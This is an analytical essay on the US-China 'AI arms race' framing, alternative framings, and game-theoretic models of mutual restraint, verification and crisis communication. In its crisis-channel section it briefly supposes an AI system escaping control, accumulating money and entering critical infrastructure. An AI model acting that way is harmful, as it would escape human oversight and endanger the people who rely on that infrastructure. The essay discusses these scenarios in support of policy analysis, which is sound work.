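# Alternatives to the AI arms race framing and what they imply for restraint

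## The arms race framing and the kinds of restraint at stake

Many American officials and technology executives describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence as an arms race between the United States and China. They usually conclude from this that if America slows down or regulates its companies, China will win. Other officials, scholars and companies describe the rivalry differently, and some of them think a better description would make it easier for both countries to hold back.

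A framing is a way of describing a situation that implies what is at stake, who the parties are and what counts as success. Describing AI as an arms race implies that the parties are two states, the stake is national power and success means being ahead. Describing it as an industrial safety problem changes all three, even though the technology is the same. The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

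Restraint means holding back from developing or using AI as fast or as freely as one could. It takes three forms:

- In a mutual slowdown, two or more rivals each develop frontier AI more slowly than they could. Washington and Beijing might, for instance, each hold their companies to one new generation of models every two years when they could manage one a year.
- A safety standard is a requirement that a system must meet whatever the pace of development. A California bill of 2024, SB 1047, would have obliged companies to test their powerful models for safety before releasing them.
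- An arms-control-style limit is an agreed ceiling or ban on a capability, an input or a use, with some means of checking compliance. A treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without human supervision would be one, if the parties could inspect each other.

American opponents of regulation have used the fear of China against safety standards as freely as against a mutual slowdown or arms-control-style limits. That fear would seem more relevant to the last two, which need the rival to hold back too, than to a safety standard, which a country can adopt alone.

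### What an arms race is

In security studies, "arms race" has a fairly strict meaning. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes its definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Wallace defines an arms race as simultaneous, abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more nations, caused by military competition between them rather than domestic politics. The nations must also be roughly comparable in capability and have closely entangled foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. The standard cases are the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, another think tank,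 points out that anyone could tell who was ahead in those contests by counting battleships or missiles.

An arms race in this sense has no finish line. When one side builds, the other matches it, and both may end up poorer with the military balance unchanged. A race in the everyday sense, such as the contest to put a person on the Moon, is won by whoever finishes first. In ordinary economic rivalry, firms compete for revenue and market share, and rival countries can both grow richer. Lewis thinks AI is mostly this kind of rivalry, since dozens of private companies are building it for profit.

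People who talk about "the AI race" often mix the three kinds of race. They can take the urgency from the arms race and the promise of final victory from the Moon landing, and apply both to what is largely a commercial contest. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars broadly agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. Many of them accept that an arms race could develop within the military uses of AI, and they often call the wider contest a "technology race".

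### How the framing reached Washington

The American arms race story begins in July 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national AI plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists three goals: to be in step with the world's advanced levels by 2020, to lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and to be the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board, gave a blunter version that November. According to the transcript of CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said that by 2025 the Chinese "will be better than us", although the plan aimed to lead only in some areas by then, and that by 2030 they would dominate the AI industries. He also compared the moment to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that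 spurred the United States to create NASA.

Schmidt disliked the phrase "arms race", though. *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (Defense One, 2017) reported that he thought defining AI as a weapon was limiting at best and inaccurate at worst. But by the end of 2019 Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, was warning in a televised debate that America might be losing "the AI arms race to China". Foreign Policy (2019) began an early critique of the idea with his remark. In 2021 a national commission led by Schmidt reported to the government. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work avoided "arms race" but wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China.

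How far had this language spread by then? CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, looked for it in more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. It counted any passage describing AI development as a race between two or more actors, military or not. Such articles grew in number, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, widened the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 sources in the United States, ending in 2020:

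| Framing | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 |

Competition was the most common of the four framings, but more than 95 percent of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI used no identifiable framing. The count is also a loose measure of arms race talk, because the search terms caught business contests as well as military ones, and about 30 percent of the competition uses came from three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire. The data end two years before ChatGPT was released. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, covers a later and much smaller sample of speech about AI in the EU, the UK and the US. Industry speakers in that sample used a race framing very consistently, while advocates and academics used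 a variety of framings.

The prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task, changed the framing after 2020. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the framing, describes how the idea spread among officials under President Biden that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that nobody could later overturn. This turned an open-ended rivalry into a race that one side could win. The administration had already restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, partly out of such concerns.

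The idea entered an official recommendation in November 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 members of the commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, approved the report. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The two specific measures listed under it were multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top-priority rating for AI supplies in defence procurement. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners a few months later and described a bipartisan appetite to outcompete China at a time when neither the new Trump administration nor Congress intended much regulation.

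President Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting on developers, when his administration published its own policy on 23 July 2025. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) gives the policy's full title as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". The official summary, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", and the first item on its first list is removing "Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The same list later includes investment in making AI systems easier to interpret and control, and in ways of evaluating them. Safety research evidently fits inside the arms race framing, much more easily than a rule that a company must satisfy before it may release a model.

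Politicians have used the framing to argue against each kind of domestic restraint. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. Vice President Vance warned that if America paused for safety, its people might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that in military AI, the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning systems whose goals do not quite match their users'. Opponents of SB 1047 had made the same case at state level. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice"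 for the underlying belief that a country becomes secure by dismantling safety oversight so as to dominate AI.

### Is it a race at all?

Scharre argues that competition over AI does not meet the definition of an arms race. He says AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, and most of what countries will gain from it has nothing to do with weapons. Military spending on AI does not fit the definition either. By one independent estimate, the American military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the contest an "adoption competition".

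The spending argument is sound within limits, but it depends on which spending one counts. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or some 30 percent a year. By that measure alone, the United States would easily pass Wallace's threshold, but Wallace meant total military spending. Most of the money in AI is also private. Scharre replies that most private investment does not go into weapons, which is true, but this will not reassure someone who expects a commercial model to double as a military asset. The two governments' behavior is better evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) finds less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and notes that Washington has repeatedly relaxed its chip export rules.

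Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that the AI race has no finish line. The Action Plan compares it to the space race, but they see no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon, only a continuing accumulation of capabilities. Leads are also hard to keep because rivals can learn from the leader's models. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. The release alone showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also train their own models on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has documented campaigns by three Chinese companies involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader that moves faster may therefore speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson add that customers in the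 commercial market switch readily between models, so being first doesn't secure their business for long.

These examples concern products that companies sold. A developer that kept its best system to itself would leak less through these channels, though spies could still steal its secrets. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have kept technological leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print advanced chips, where the advantage lies in factories and craft knowledge that no one can copy from a paper. This is quite a large concession because AI runs on such chips.

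Defenders of the framing reply first that military competition in AI is real whatever one calls it, and the critics largely agree. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. He worries that armies will automate decisions merely to keep up with each other's speed, or field systems before testing them. He cites the V-22 Osprey aircraft as a warning. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, so testing can be cut short even without a rival. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) keeps the word "race" and counts two, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, both barely controlled.

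The other part of the reply is about AI that improves AI. If a system can speed up the research that produces its successor, a small lead might compound into one that nobody can close, and the race would have a finish line after all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotates a policy framework whose drafters report early signs of such self-improvement and expect it to intensify competition among developers and nations. Arbel and Tokson answer that a lead would last only if the returns to self-improvement were exponential. They expect hardware and electricity limits to make returns diminish, so a rival would catch up once its own systems entered the same cycle. But they base this on how technologies usually develop and on the past record of AI training, and neither involved a technology that did its own research.

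Even a short lead could decide the race if the leader used it to disable its rival. Arbel and Tokson accept this, and say that politicians who mean conquest by "winning" should admit it. A decisive win therefore remains possible, depending on how sharply self-improvement increases AI capabilities and on what the leader is prepared to do. That possibility is a weak reason to treat every current testing rule as a step towards defeat.

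### The alternatives

Five other framings are in use. Under managed strategic competition, the United States and China remain open rivals but use communication channels and a few rules to keep the rivalry within agreed limits. Those who appeal to national self-interest want each country to make its own AI safer for its own reasons, without waiting for a binding deal. In a race to the top, developers gain by being safer, so rivals copy their safety practices. Deterrence with arms control is meant to keep either side from rushing for dominance, through each side's power to hurt the other and limits that both can check. Common security is the doctrine that rivals who can destroy each other can be safe only together. Its advocates extend it to the danger that people everywhere could lose the ability to correct or stop an AI system acting against their interests.

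## How a framing can make restraint easier or harder

A framing can affect restraint through the rivalry itself and through domestic politics. A government that describes the contest differently may expect something different from winning, from losing and from its rival, and so make a different choice. At home, the way politicians describe a rival can determine which laws they dare to propose, whatever the rival is actually doing.

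### The security dilemma

The first route starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions provoke another's. In the classic account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explains that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each has to protect itself, and many of the tools for doing so can also hurt others. A navy built to guard merchant ships, unlike bars on a house's windows, can also be used to raid neighbours' coasts. Before the First World War, the British objected that Germany's new fleet could only be a weapon against them. Jervis thinks they were right, but they often overlooked that their own fleet put German trade and colonies at risk in any quarrel.

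The dilemma is worst for governments that do not notice it. If leaders assume everyone knows their weapons are defensive, they will conclude that a rival who objects has hostile plans. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, for example, told the Senate in 1949 that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors, so any country that complained about it was showing a guilty conscience.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. According to the paper, China also does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If so, the United States could start a race by sprinting to insure against one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that arms races do not reliably cause wars, and that much depends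 on whether attack is easier than defence and whether the two sides are reacting to each other or just modernising at the same time.

Jervis also gives a small example of how the description of a policy question can settle it before any debate. A 1903 British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. It compared three outcomes, in which only Britain built, only Russia built, or both did. It favoured building because the second outcome was much the worst for Britain. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

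### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Two rival governments each choose once, at the same time, whether to hold back on AI or race. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one government, and the other faces the same table.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the government gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the rival races, the government gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So both race and each gets 1, although each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance doesn't help, because a government certain that its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

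A government might lower the 5 to 3 if it concludes that winning is worth less than it thought, perhaps because rivals copy new models within months, or that winning is dangerous, since the winner might lose control of what it built. It would then prefer to hold back if its rival does too, and to race if its rival races. This is an assurance game, which Jervis calls the Stag Hunt after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

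In an assurance game, the better choice depends on the chance, p, that the rival will hold back. On average, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 2p + 1. Holding back is therefore better when p is above 1/2.

Suppose the government has a safeguard against cheating, such as a reserve of chips and staff that would let it restart quickly, and this raises the 0 to, say, 0.5. Holding back is then worth 4p + 0.5(1 − p), and the threshold falls to 1/3. A government that thinks its rival will probably cheat may still find it worth holding back.

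Jervis thought the fear of being exploited (the 0 in the table) was the strongest force in the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. For the same reason, some American defence analysts around 1960 thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. A less vulnerable Soviet Union would have less reason to act hastily.

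Race rhetoric pushes these numbers the other way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's September 2026 announcement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He was putting a very high value on the 5 and, by implication, a very low one on the 0.

### Does fear of disaster help?

A more elaborate model supports the idea that fear of losing control can turn a race into an assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, and allows the harm to exceed that value.

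When two evenly matched states think losing control would do little harm, the only stable outcome is that both race. If they think it would do more harm, a mutual pause becomes stable too, though each state still has to believe that the other will pause. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* had already argued that the superpowers face this kind of trust problem. If the two states expect even greater harm, each pauses whatever the other does. A pause becomes stable at a lower level of expected harm when the winner would gain less, or when states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the harm they perceive, and cite opinion polls among their evidence that perceived harm is rising.

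They also find that when one state is well ahead, it may pause for fear of catastrophe while the state behind races because it sees its one chance to overtake. Persuading only the leader may therefore not be enough to stop the race. A framing that calms Washington but not Beijing, or the reverse, could have this result.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model of a race to artificial general intelligence, a player that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. The expected harm is the same whether the player waits or deploys, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not make anyone more reluctant to deploy. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds its fire survives as long as its rival is deterred, so the more destructive a war would be, the more a state must expect to gain before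 it strikes first.

The worked example can accommodate both results. Suppose a disaster hurts everyone whenever anyone races, lowering the payoff by 2 in each of the three outcomes where that happens. The 5 becomes 3, the 1 becomes −1 and the 0 becomes −2. If the rival races, racing still beats holding back by 1, because the disaster does the same harm either way. If the rival holds back, holding back is better, by 4 to 3. The threshold is again 1/2. Fear of a shared disaster restrains a government only if it thinks the rival might stop too, so a framing built on that fear must also give it a reason to think so.

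### Repeated rounds and slow detection

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so we can model them as playing the game in the original table, with its payoffs of 5 and 0, over many rounds. Each government holds back until it catches the other racing, then races in every later round. The discount factor, d, is the value a government puts today on one unit of payoff in the next round. It ranges from near 0 for an impatient government to near 1 for a patient one. The number of rounds a government can race before the other finds out is k.

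A government that always holds back gets 4 in every round, which is worth 4/(1 − d) in total. A government that cheats gets 5 in each of the k rounds before it is detected and 1 in every later round, for a total of (5 − 4dᵏ)/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, or dᵏ ≥ 1/4. If the other side detects cheating after one round, d has to be at least 0.25, so even a fairly short-sighted government will keep the deal. If detection takes four rounds, d has to be at least about 0.71.

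So restraint can hold between rivals who would each like to cheat, provided they detect cheating soon enough. The 1/4 is the gain from cheating (5 − 4) divided by the loss from being caught (5 − 1). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives the same ratio in a model of a pause between two AI powers, where it is the chance of detection needed to deter a secret advance. With the payoffs Gan chose, that chance is about 32 percent. Inspectors therefore do not have to catch every violation to deter cheating, though at that level a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

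In Gan's model, the time available for catching a cheat shrinks during the pause. Both sides stop developing better AI, but their stock of chips keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. At the start of the pause, the weaker side would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Faster cheating requires closer monitoring, and in the main example the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on invented payoffs and are not forecasts, but the time for catching a cheat would shrink whatever the payoffs, in any pause that let chip production continue.

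Two more conditions have to hold, and a framing can undermine either. The threat to punish a cheat works only if there will be later rounds. If leaders believe that whoever reaches some level of AI first wins for good, they will expect a single successful breach to end the game. That puts them back in the one-round game, where racing is always the better choice. This is probably the greatest harm that talk of a "decisive strategic advantage" does to the prospects of an agreement. Jervis recommends breaking one large transaction into a series of small ones, so that neither side can lose much at any step, but this helps only if both sides expect the later steps to happen.

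The other condition is that the threat to resume racing must be believable. In the example it is, because a government gets 1 if it races against a racer and 0 if it stands still. But a framing that convinces a government that an all-out race is close to suicide may weaken the threat, because its rival may expect it not to race even after being cheated. Gan finds this when using the model's more alarming figures, in which an immediate race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, and its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Jervis describes the same problem in the game of Chicken, where each side fears a breakdown so much that the other can exploit that fear.

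### What words can change

Words can change the 5 because it is only a belief about what winning would bring. They can change the 1 in the same way, by persuading leaders that a race in which everyone takes part is worse than they thought. A leader with some record of keeping such promises can also raise p for a while by saying publicly that the country will stop when its rival does.

Shortening k requires verification, not speeches. Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to an agreement, such as inspectors, chip counts, records of training runs, or spies. Raising the 0 usually takes something physical too, such as the reserve of chips in the example. Verification also supports p much better than words do. Jervis writes that when each side is ready to cooperate if the other does, inspection can relieve immediate worries and give warning of trouble, although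 even perfect inspection cannot show what the other side will want in ten years. The discount factor depends partly on temperament and partly on politics, since a government that expects to lose the next election may care little about later rounds.

Verification also has a limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which looks at agreements enforced through AI hardware, proposes judging each kind of agreement by how much the first side to break it would improve its chance of winning the race. If an agreement only lets the parties watch each other, one of them might still be able to break it suddenly. The others would find out quickly, but the cheat might already have gained too much. In the example, k would be small and the 5 would be just as tempting.

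### Rivals who cut corners on safety

The table treats restraint as all or nothing, but safety standards can be more or less strict. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors who all keep developing AI and decide how much safety to give up. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus s, builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

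A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe and successful AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), where no team gains by changing its own level. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

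With μ set at 1, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Two teams, everybody knows every team's capability | 67% | 42% |
| Five teams, nobody knows any team's capability | 80% | 60% |
| Five teams, everybody knows every team's capability | 83% | 67% |

A framing most directly affects the value of enmity, e. A politician who warns that a Chinese lead in AI would mean enslavement is putting e close to 1, and someone who believes the warning should be willing to accept a large risk of disaster to prevent that lead. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every row, though by much less with five teams than with two. It is unclear which rows fit the present contest, since there are two superpowers but more than two leading companies, and a friendlier description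 of China would do little to stop American companies from undercutting each other.

In the model, the teams are safest when nobody knows how capable anybody is, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. This doesn't count against inspecting compliance with an agreement, because the teams in the model have no agreement and use what they learn only to decide how much safety to drop. But the finding does give negotiators a reason to prefer inspections that show whether a rival is complying and reveal as little as possible about how good its systems are.

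### The domestic route

Race talk can also prevent restraint without affecting the rival. Abiri gives examples from American politics. In its 2025 submission on the government's AI plan, OpenAI argued that state rules could weaken the country's economic competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Its supporters warned that China would win the race without it. The argument predates the current contest, as Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

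Abiri sees a similar but narrower process in China. Beijing's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the blanket licensing in an earlier draft but kept strict content controls and compulsory security assessments. Abiri admits that the evidence for China is weaker, because officials there do not deliberate in public and outsiders have to infer their motives from speeches and successive drafts. Internationally, each power avoids binding limits that might restrain it more than its rival. Abiri reads the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England as binding its signatories only to meet again.

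Giving up regulation in order to win makes sense, according to Abiri, only if three assumptions are all true:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter.
- Being first adds more to national security than hasty deployment takes away.

The evidence against the first assumption is the most concrete. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity at the time, and its private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion against China's $9.3 billion. Like Arbel and Tokson's examples, though, the Chatbot Arena figures cover only released products. Abiri has less evidence on the second assumption, since much of the research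 on whether regulation slows innovation concerns environmental rules. Whether the third assumption holds depends on which dangers one considers and how soon they arrive.

The second assumption matters more than it might seem to. If a testing requirement delays a company by two weeks, a country that adopts it has hardly held back in the worked example's sense and doesn't need to consider what its rival will do. Describing AI development as a race obscures the difference between a requirement like this and one that would slow the country down substantially.

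### Do framings matter at all?

Realists, who explain what states do by their power and interests, would object that governments and companies choose the descriptions that suit them, and that a new description will not change their interests. The history of the race framing gives this objection some support. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how leading AI companies shifted over about two years from talking about benefits for all humanity to warning about China, as they sought government support and tried to avoid unwelcome regulation. Abiri agrees that the case for deregulation survives because it serves companies and politicians.

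*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the realist view into a formula. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient". If that coefficient is above zero, a country that pauses for safety while its rival continues becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. But the formula leaves the danger of uncontrollable AI out of each country's security. It therefore describes governments that have already accepted the race framing, and doesn't show that they had to.

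Interests also don't fully determine what a government does. Jervis points out that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from the vulnerability they have. Between the world wars, Britain and France faced the same Germany. France saw more of a threat and kept the larger army, while Britain thought conciliation might turn Germany into a supporter of the existing order. Even American officials serving the same government, with the same interests, disagreed over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its opponents believed the country was safe enough to let the Soviets get ahead for a time, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. The facts about AI are even less settled, so the way the situation is described can have more influence on what leaders decide.

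Werner adds that people in Beijing also read the companies' warnings, which are meant for officials in Washington. If China's leaders come to believe that falling behind in AI means permanent subjugation, they have reason either to spend whatever it takes to catch up or to stop American development by force, perhaps by moving against Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. A slogan that began as lobbying could then become true. Werner is inferring what Chinese leaders would logically do and has no evidence of what they have decided, but the inference follows the ordinary security dilemma and doesn't assume that they are unusually fearful.

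The realists are right that a framing needs some basis in fact. On one account in the literature that Hatz reviews, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. A better framing in 1946 would probably not have produced it. Framings that are sympathetic to a rival can also be wrong. In the 1930s British leaders, who had learned from the First World War to fear needless escalation, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but Jervis says it "helped destroy Europe". A framing that recommends restraint should leave a country tolerably safe even if the rival turns out to be as bad as the hawks say.

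### Five tests

Restraint is politically sustainable if it can survive domestic opposition, a change of government and a scare about the rival. Five questions help to judge whether a framing could sustain restraint through all three.

1. Can hawks adopt it? Werner observes that competition with China has been almost the only argument able to win support from both American parties for large public spending, even on the climate. A framing that asks officials to stop thinking of China as a rival starts with very few votes. One that lets them go on thinking so, and gives them a selfish reason to hold back, has a better chance.

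2. Does it work without trust? In the one-round example no amount of trust is enough while the prize is 5, and when it is 3 a government needs better than even odds that its rival will hold back. A framing does better if it lowers the odds required, or if it gives each side its own reason to behave well. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models one such reason. A state close to a decisive advantage in AI wants to show that it would not use the advantage against its rival's sovereignty, because a rival that expects the worst may attack first.

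3. Does it survive a scare about cheating or catching up? Suppose reports of a secret data centre cut a government's confidence in its rival from 60 to 40 percent. Restraint collapses if the threshold is 1/2 and continues if a safeguard has lowered it to 1/3. Scares also feed themselves, since a government that voices its suspicions gives the other side reason to expect a breach and to prepare one of its own.

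4. Can the rival accept it at home? The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Moscow rejected it, according to a study that Hatz summarises, because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A freeze on frontier AI at today's levels would have the same flaw in Chinese eyes if it left American companies in front.

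5. Does it outlast a change of government? As Jervis says, leaders cannot bind their successors, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI safety order soon after taking office. The repeated game shows how much this matters. If there is some chance each round that a new government will tear up the deal, both sides have to multiply the discount factor by the chance that the deal survives. When cheating takes four rounds to detect, a 30 percent risk of repudiation per round is enough to make cheating pay, however patient the two governments are.

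## Managed strategic competition

Managed strategic competition requires fewer concessions from hawks than the other alternatives do, because the United States and China remain open rivals and add only communication channels and a few rules. Most of what the two governments have agreed on about AI since 2023, under both a Democratic and a Republican US president, fits this pattern.

### Where the idea came from

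Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan set out an American version in "Competition Without Catastrophe", a 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs. Both had served under President Obama and soon ran China policy under President Biden, Sullivan as national security adviser and Campbell as the senior White House official for Asia. They argued that the long American effort to change China by engaging with it was over, but they opposed replacing it with a new Cold War. Containment was based on the expectation that the Soviet Union would eventually give way. Campbell and Sullivan expected China to last, so they proposed to treat competition as "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved". On dangers that both countries face, they wanted Washington to compete first, then offer to cooperate, and refuse to make concessions on other matters in return for Chinese help.

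Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and a scholar of China, proposed "managed strategic competition" in another Foreign Affairs essay, "Short of War", in 2021. Rudd wanted the United States and China to agree on a few hard limits, such as no cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure and more restraint around Taiwan. Within those limits, they would keep competing in military strength, wealth and technology. They would cooperate where their interests coincided, including on an agreement about acceptable military uses of AI.

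Campbell and Sullivan were writing a strategy for one country, while Rudd's plan requires both countries to take part. If either side breaks the plan's rules, the other is no longer bound by them. As in the repeated game, that penalty deters violations only if both governments expect the contest to continue and can detect cheating soon enough.

### How each part would restrain AI

The framing has four parts: accepted rivalry, red lines, crisis channels and limited cooperation.

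Accepting the rivalry does not restrain anyone by itself, but it does protect politicians who negotiate with Beijing, since they can truthfully tell voters that they are still competing. It can also change what leaders think they are competing for. If the rivalry is lasting, no single lead will settle it, and a government that cheats today has to deal with the same rival tomorrow. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) finds this view in the Biden administration, whose officials treated AI as a race that a country could lead but not necessarily win, so they tried to slow China's progress while also working on safety. Trump's officials instead think that the United States can win, and they give less weight to anything that does not affect the result. A president who believes the race can be won can evidently still hold talks with China, but that belief removes much of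 the reason to expect the talks to restrain anyone.

Red lines would set limits like those in arms control, mostly on how states use AI. The obvious candidates are acts that neither side wants to commit or suffer, such as letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon. There may be few such acts. Werbach points out that many other dangerous abilities have military or intelligence value, including finding unknown software flaws to attack, recruiting spies through highly persuasive messages and sabotaging an enemy's AI. Each government fears the other having these abilities but is unlikely to give up its own.

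Crisis channels are meant to stop an accident from turning into a conflict. They do not limit what either country builds or deploys. A 2024 Lawfare article describes a hypothetical case in which an American autonomous weapon loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the American military wants to tell China's that whatever the weapon is doing is unintended. In another of its scenarios, China learns that an AI system in a third country has begun accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure, and China and the United States have only minutes to respond together.

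A call is useful only if the person receiving it has some reason to believe it. Suppose American officials find an AI agent from a Chinese data centre inside a power company's network, and think an attack and an accident are equally likely. A Chinese official calls to say it was an accident. An attacker would say the same, so the Americans should still put the chance of an attack at 50 percent. Now suppose the official also hands over the agent's instructions and a way to shut it down. If China would do this nine times in ten after an accident but only one time in ten during an attack, the Americans should lower their estimate to 10 percent. (These numbers are illustrative.) A channel between the two governments therefore needs technical staff and an agreed list of what to send. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reaches a similar view, and recommends a dedicated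 channel because the existing Beijing-Washington hotline and the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience.

A duty to report incidents could also help with verification, because a government that describes how its system escaped control reveals something about what it has been building. This verification would be weak, since a government with a secret programme could keep quiet about it.

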